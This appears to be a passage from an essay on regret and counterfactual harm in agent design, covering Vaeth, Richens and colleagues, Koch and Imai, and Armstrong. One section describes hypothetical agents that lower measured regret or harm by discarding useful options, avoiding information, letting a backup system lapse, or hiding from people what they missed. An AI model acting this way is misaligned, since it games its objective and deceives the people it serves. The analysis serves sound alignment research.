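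A designer who does not know β must choose one Q for every agent. Vaeth proves that the best solution is unique and consists of regret and rejoicing, with a Q that grows more than proportionally with the gap. If half the agents have β = 1, half have β = 0.5, and λ = 1, the best Q turns a gap of 0.81 into 1, an increase of less than a quarter, but it turns a gap of 4.15 into 8. At the larger gap, the unbiased agents almost never make mistakes, so the size of the penalty matters mainly for the biased agents, whose stakes need doubling.

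Vaeth derives a property slightly weaker than convexity, which is that Q(kd) must exceed k · Q(d) for every k above 1 and positive d. He shows that pairwise regret theory needs exactly this property to produce three patterns together: the Allais choices for separate draws, the similar choices between $3,000 and $4,000, and the purchase of both lottery tickets and insurance.

The instilled regret does little harm in the setting for which the designer chose it. The agent pays too much attention to high-stakes states, but it then chooses the same action as an agent without regret would choose with the same beliefs. The familiar distortions appear when the agent is given odds that it cannot estimate better by thinking more.

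Regret had the opposite effect on Wang's student, who avoided information so she would not learn that she had chosen the wrong degree. Vaeth's agent always learns the true state afterwards, so it cannot avoid the comparison and can only prepare for it. In experiments Jochen Reb published in 2008, people took longer to decide and gathered more information when he made regret more prominent, which supports Vaeth's assumption.

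The argument applies less well to artificial agents than to children. A designer who can measure how much computation an agent uses can reward that computation directly, and one who can measure the agent's bias can scale up its rewards. Either method would achieve the ideal result without regret. Vaeth also assumes that no option looks better than the others before the agent starts thinking, which is often untrue of practical decisions.

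### Penalising harm

Another reason to count forgone outcomes is ethical. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all those who receive it, would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically favour treatment 1 for this reason.

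They define the harm of an action as the amount by which the person would have been better off under a default action, here no treatment. A harm-averse agent maximises

EU(a) − k · E[max(0, u(default) − u(a))],

where both utilities refer to the same state and k is the agent's harm aversion. With survival worth 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1k.

A penalty proportional to ordinary regret would cancel out of this comparison because the best option on the menu is never worse than the realised outcome, so the size of every gap counts. The harm penalty counts only the cases in which the agent did worse than the default. Gains over the default do not offset these losses, so the penalty affects choices even though it is proportional.

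Harm aversion also differs from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80, and her return is normally distributed with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds a certain $10 to whatever she would have earned. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the trade, because it leaves the variance unchanged, and prefers to shrink or cancel the investment. A harm-averse assistant never reduces her expected return. But it is not necessarily cautious, and multiplies her investment by 20 unless k is above about 12, because her expected gain is much larger than the expected harm.

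Subtracting extra points for deaths under treatment 2 would make an agent with an ordinary objective behave the same way, but only while treatment 2 is the harmful one. If the two treatments swapped properties, the agent would choose treatment 1 and harm patients for no benefit. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, for any objective that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the realised outcome, some change in how actions produce outcomes makes the agent choose needless harm, even if it retrains after the change. An agent with the harm-averse objective avoids needless harm in every environment, provided that it has a correct causal model of that environment.

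Richens and colleagues also applied the idea to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Setting k to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. A dose with 90% less expected harm than the standard choice had only 2% less effect on symptoms.

The agent's preference depends on which treatment is the default. If treatment 2 were already standard practice, it would cause no harm by definition. Assuming that a patient's responses to the two treatments are independent, treatment 1 would then harm the 16% of patients who would die under it but survive under treatment 2, so the agent would now prefer treatment 2.

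An overseer may also want to know whether an AI system expects its own decisions to cause harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that a system's observed behaviour narrows down what it could believe about this, which suggests that an overseer can infer those beliefs approximately from data.

### What the data cannot show

The drug model had to make assumptions about how each patient would have fared without the drug, because no patient both takes and does not take the same dose. This problem affects any objective that compares realised and forgone outcomes. Suppose a perfect trial finds that 80% of treated patients survive and 50% of untreated ones do. At least three different populations fit these results:

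| Patients who survive | No harm | Some harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| whatever happens | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| only if treated | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| only if untreated | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| in neither case | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The first population matches treatment 1 and the second matches treatment 2, so a trial could not show which treatment it had tested, however many patients it enrolled. But the difference can determine whether an agent should treat at all. For an agent with k = 2, treating is better than not treating by 0.3 in the first population and by 0.1 in the second, but worse by 0.1 in the third.

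Some objectives escape the problem. Let a be the value of treating someone who survives only if treated, and b the cost of treating someone who survives only if untreated. Leaving aside the price of the drug, the advantage of treating is

a · P(only if treated) − b · P(only if untreated).

The trial shows the difference between the two probabilities, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, but not either probability separately. If a = b, the advantage is 0.3a and the data are sufficient. The data are not sufficient for an agent that follows the principle "do no harm", because its b is higher than its a.

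Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove the general version. Even if nothing unrecorded influenced who got which treatment, data can settle every comparison between policies only when the objective is additive, meaning that it has the form

ũ(d; y) = h(y) + Σ w_k(d, y_k), summed over all options k.

Each w_k depends on the decision and on the outcome of one option. The term h can depend on all the outcomes together, but it does not depend on the decision, so it cancels when the agent compares policies.

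This is the weaker condition that Koch and colleagues described. It goes beyond ordinary utility only when there are three or more options. With two options, an agent that feels a fixed regret whenever the other option would have succeeded would make the same choices as an agent without regret that places a higher value on its own successes.

Koch and Imai illustrate the effect of a third option with the example of a judge who can release a defendant, release them under supervision or detain them until trial. The judge regrets a harsh decision if a milder one would also have prevented a crime. If the judge could only release or detain, raising the value of a successful release would have the same effect as this regret. With supervision as an option, raising that value also favors release over supervision, which the judge may not want. According to Koch and Imai, an additive objective can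 account for how difficult a decision was, because success counts for more when few of the alternatives would have worked.

Their theorem is awkward for pairwise regret theory because it implies that, when outcomes have more than two levels, data can always settle the agent's choice between two options only if regret has no effect on that choice. The choice depends on the expected value of Q(u₁ − u₀), which is additive only if it splits into one term for each option. This requires Q(2) = 2Q(1) and, by the same reasoning, a Q that is linear across all possible gaps. With a linear Q, regret doesn't change the choice. Otherwise, the designer has to assume how the two options' outcomes are related.

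One such assumption is that treatment never makes anyone worse off. Koch and Imai show that every objective for success-or-failure outcomes is then additive. In the example, this assumption leaves only the first population, but only because it assumes the harm does not occur. Simulators are a better solution, because the designer can rerun the same level with a different action and observe both outcomes.

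### Lowering regret without doing better

Even an agent that knows every forgone outcome may pursue regret in ways its designer did not intend. If it values each outcome at its utility minus k times its regret, it maximises (1 + k) · EU − k · E[b], where b is the benchmark, so it can gain by lowering the benchmark as well as by raising its expected utility. Removing an option that lowers the expected benchmark by B and expected utility by c is therefore worthwhile whenever

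c < B · k / (1 + k).

For the cook with the doubtful egg, for example, cracking it has an expected utility of 6.5 and an expected regret of 2.1. If the cook smashes the egg on the floor first, only the small omelette is left, which has a utility of 6 and no regret. Smashing the egg lowers the benchmark by 2.6 and expected utility by 0.5, so the cook does it if k is greater than about 0.24. Sarver's diner avoided the restaurant with the larger menu for the same reason. An artificial agent could likewise refuse a useful tool or delete an alternative plan, because having more options raises its benchmark as well as its expected utility.

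An agent can also lower its regret by avoiding information, if regret is measured against what the agent knows it could have had. One estimate defines regret as the highest reward ever earned on a level minus the current average. By this estimate, an agent that once earned 10 and now averages 6 has a regret of 4, while an agent that always earns 5 and has never tried anything that might earn more has a regret of 0. This does no harm in the training methods described earlier, because the student's objective is reward. It would become a problem if the designer trained the student to minimize this estimate instead.

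The obvious remedy is to fix the benchmark in advance and have something other than the agent calculate it. If the benchmark still includes the smashed egg, smashing it raises expected regret from 2.1 to 2.6, so the cook has no reason to do it. But with a fixed benchmark, a penalty proportional to regret leads to the same choices as ordinary utility. Regret changes the agent's choices only if the penalty is nonlinear or the agent has several priors.

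Comparing outcomes with a default action does not remove the problem entirely. Richens and colleagues concentrate on single decisions. In a longer task, an agent that recalculated the default at each step could first make the default worse, for instance by letting a backup system lapse, which would make its later actions look less harmful.

### Regret as evidence of what people want

A designer can also use people's regret as evidence about their values, without giving the agent any regret of its own. In *Normative assumptions*, Stuart Armstrong starts from the claim that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants. A person who wants a sword and acts sensibly behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid swords but always does the opposite of what would achieve that. An observer needs an assumption that goes beyond the behaviour to tell them apart, and Armstrong suggests that expressions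 of regret carry information about a person's true goals.

In his example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone, with equal probability. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. An observer needs the assumption to conclude that the person prefers the sword, because the remarks alone show only what the person says in each case. Even then, the person might want the sword, intend to lie about it and fail. If they also take steps to get swords whenever they can, the simplest explanation is that they want swords and act sensibly.

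The assumption holds only in some contexts. People hide their disappointment from a generous relative, and one of Armstrong's readers points out that someone who regrets every choice reveals nothing by it. Armstrong suggests asking people which expressions of regret are genuine, or looking for signs of regret in the brain and body. According to a later reply, newer work has mostly superseded the post. Regret is also better evidence of the outcomes people want than of the decisions they approve of because, as Sugden argued, they can regret losing a bet they still think was good.

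When a system learns a reward function by asking people which of two clips of behaviour they prefer, its designer has to assume what people are comparing. Suppose one clip shows a robot walking straight towards a distant goal, and the other shows a robot that starts beside the goal and wanders off. Neither reaches it. If people compare the total reward in each clip, they should be indifferent. If they compare regret, meaning how far each robot fell short of the best it could have done, they should prefer the first. If the designer wrongly assumed they were comparing total reward, the system would learn to reward the walking itself.

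Armstrong warns that designers should balance the regret assumption with other assumptions, or they might create a regret-minimiser. A system that aimed only to reduce the regret people express could do so by hiding what they had missed, as the cook did by throwing away the egg unopened.
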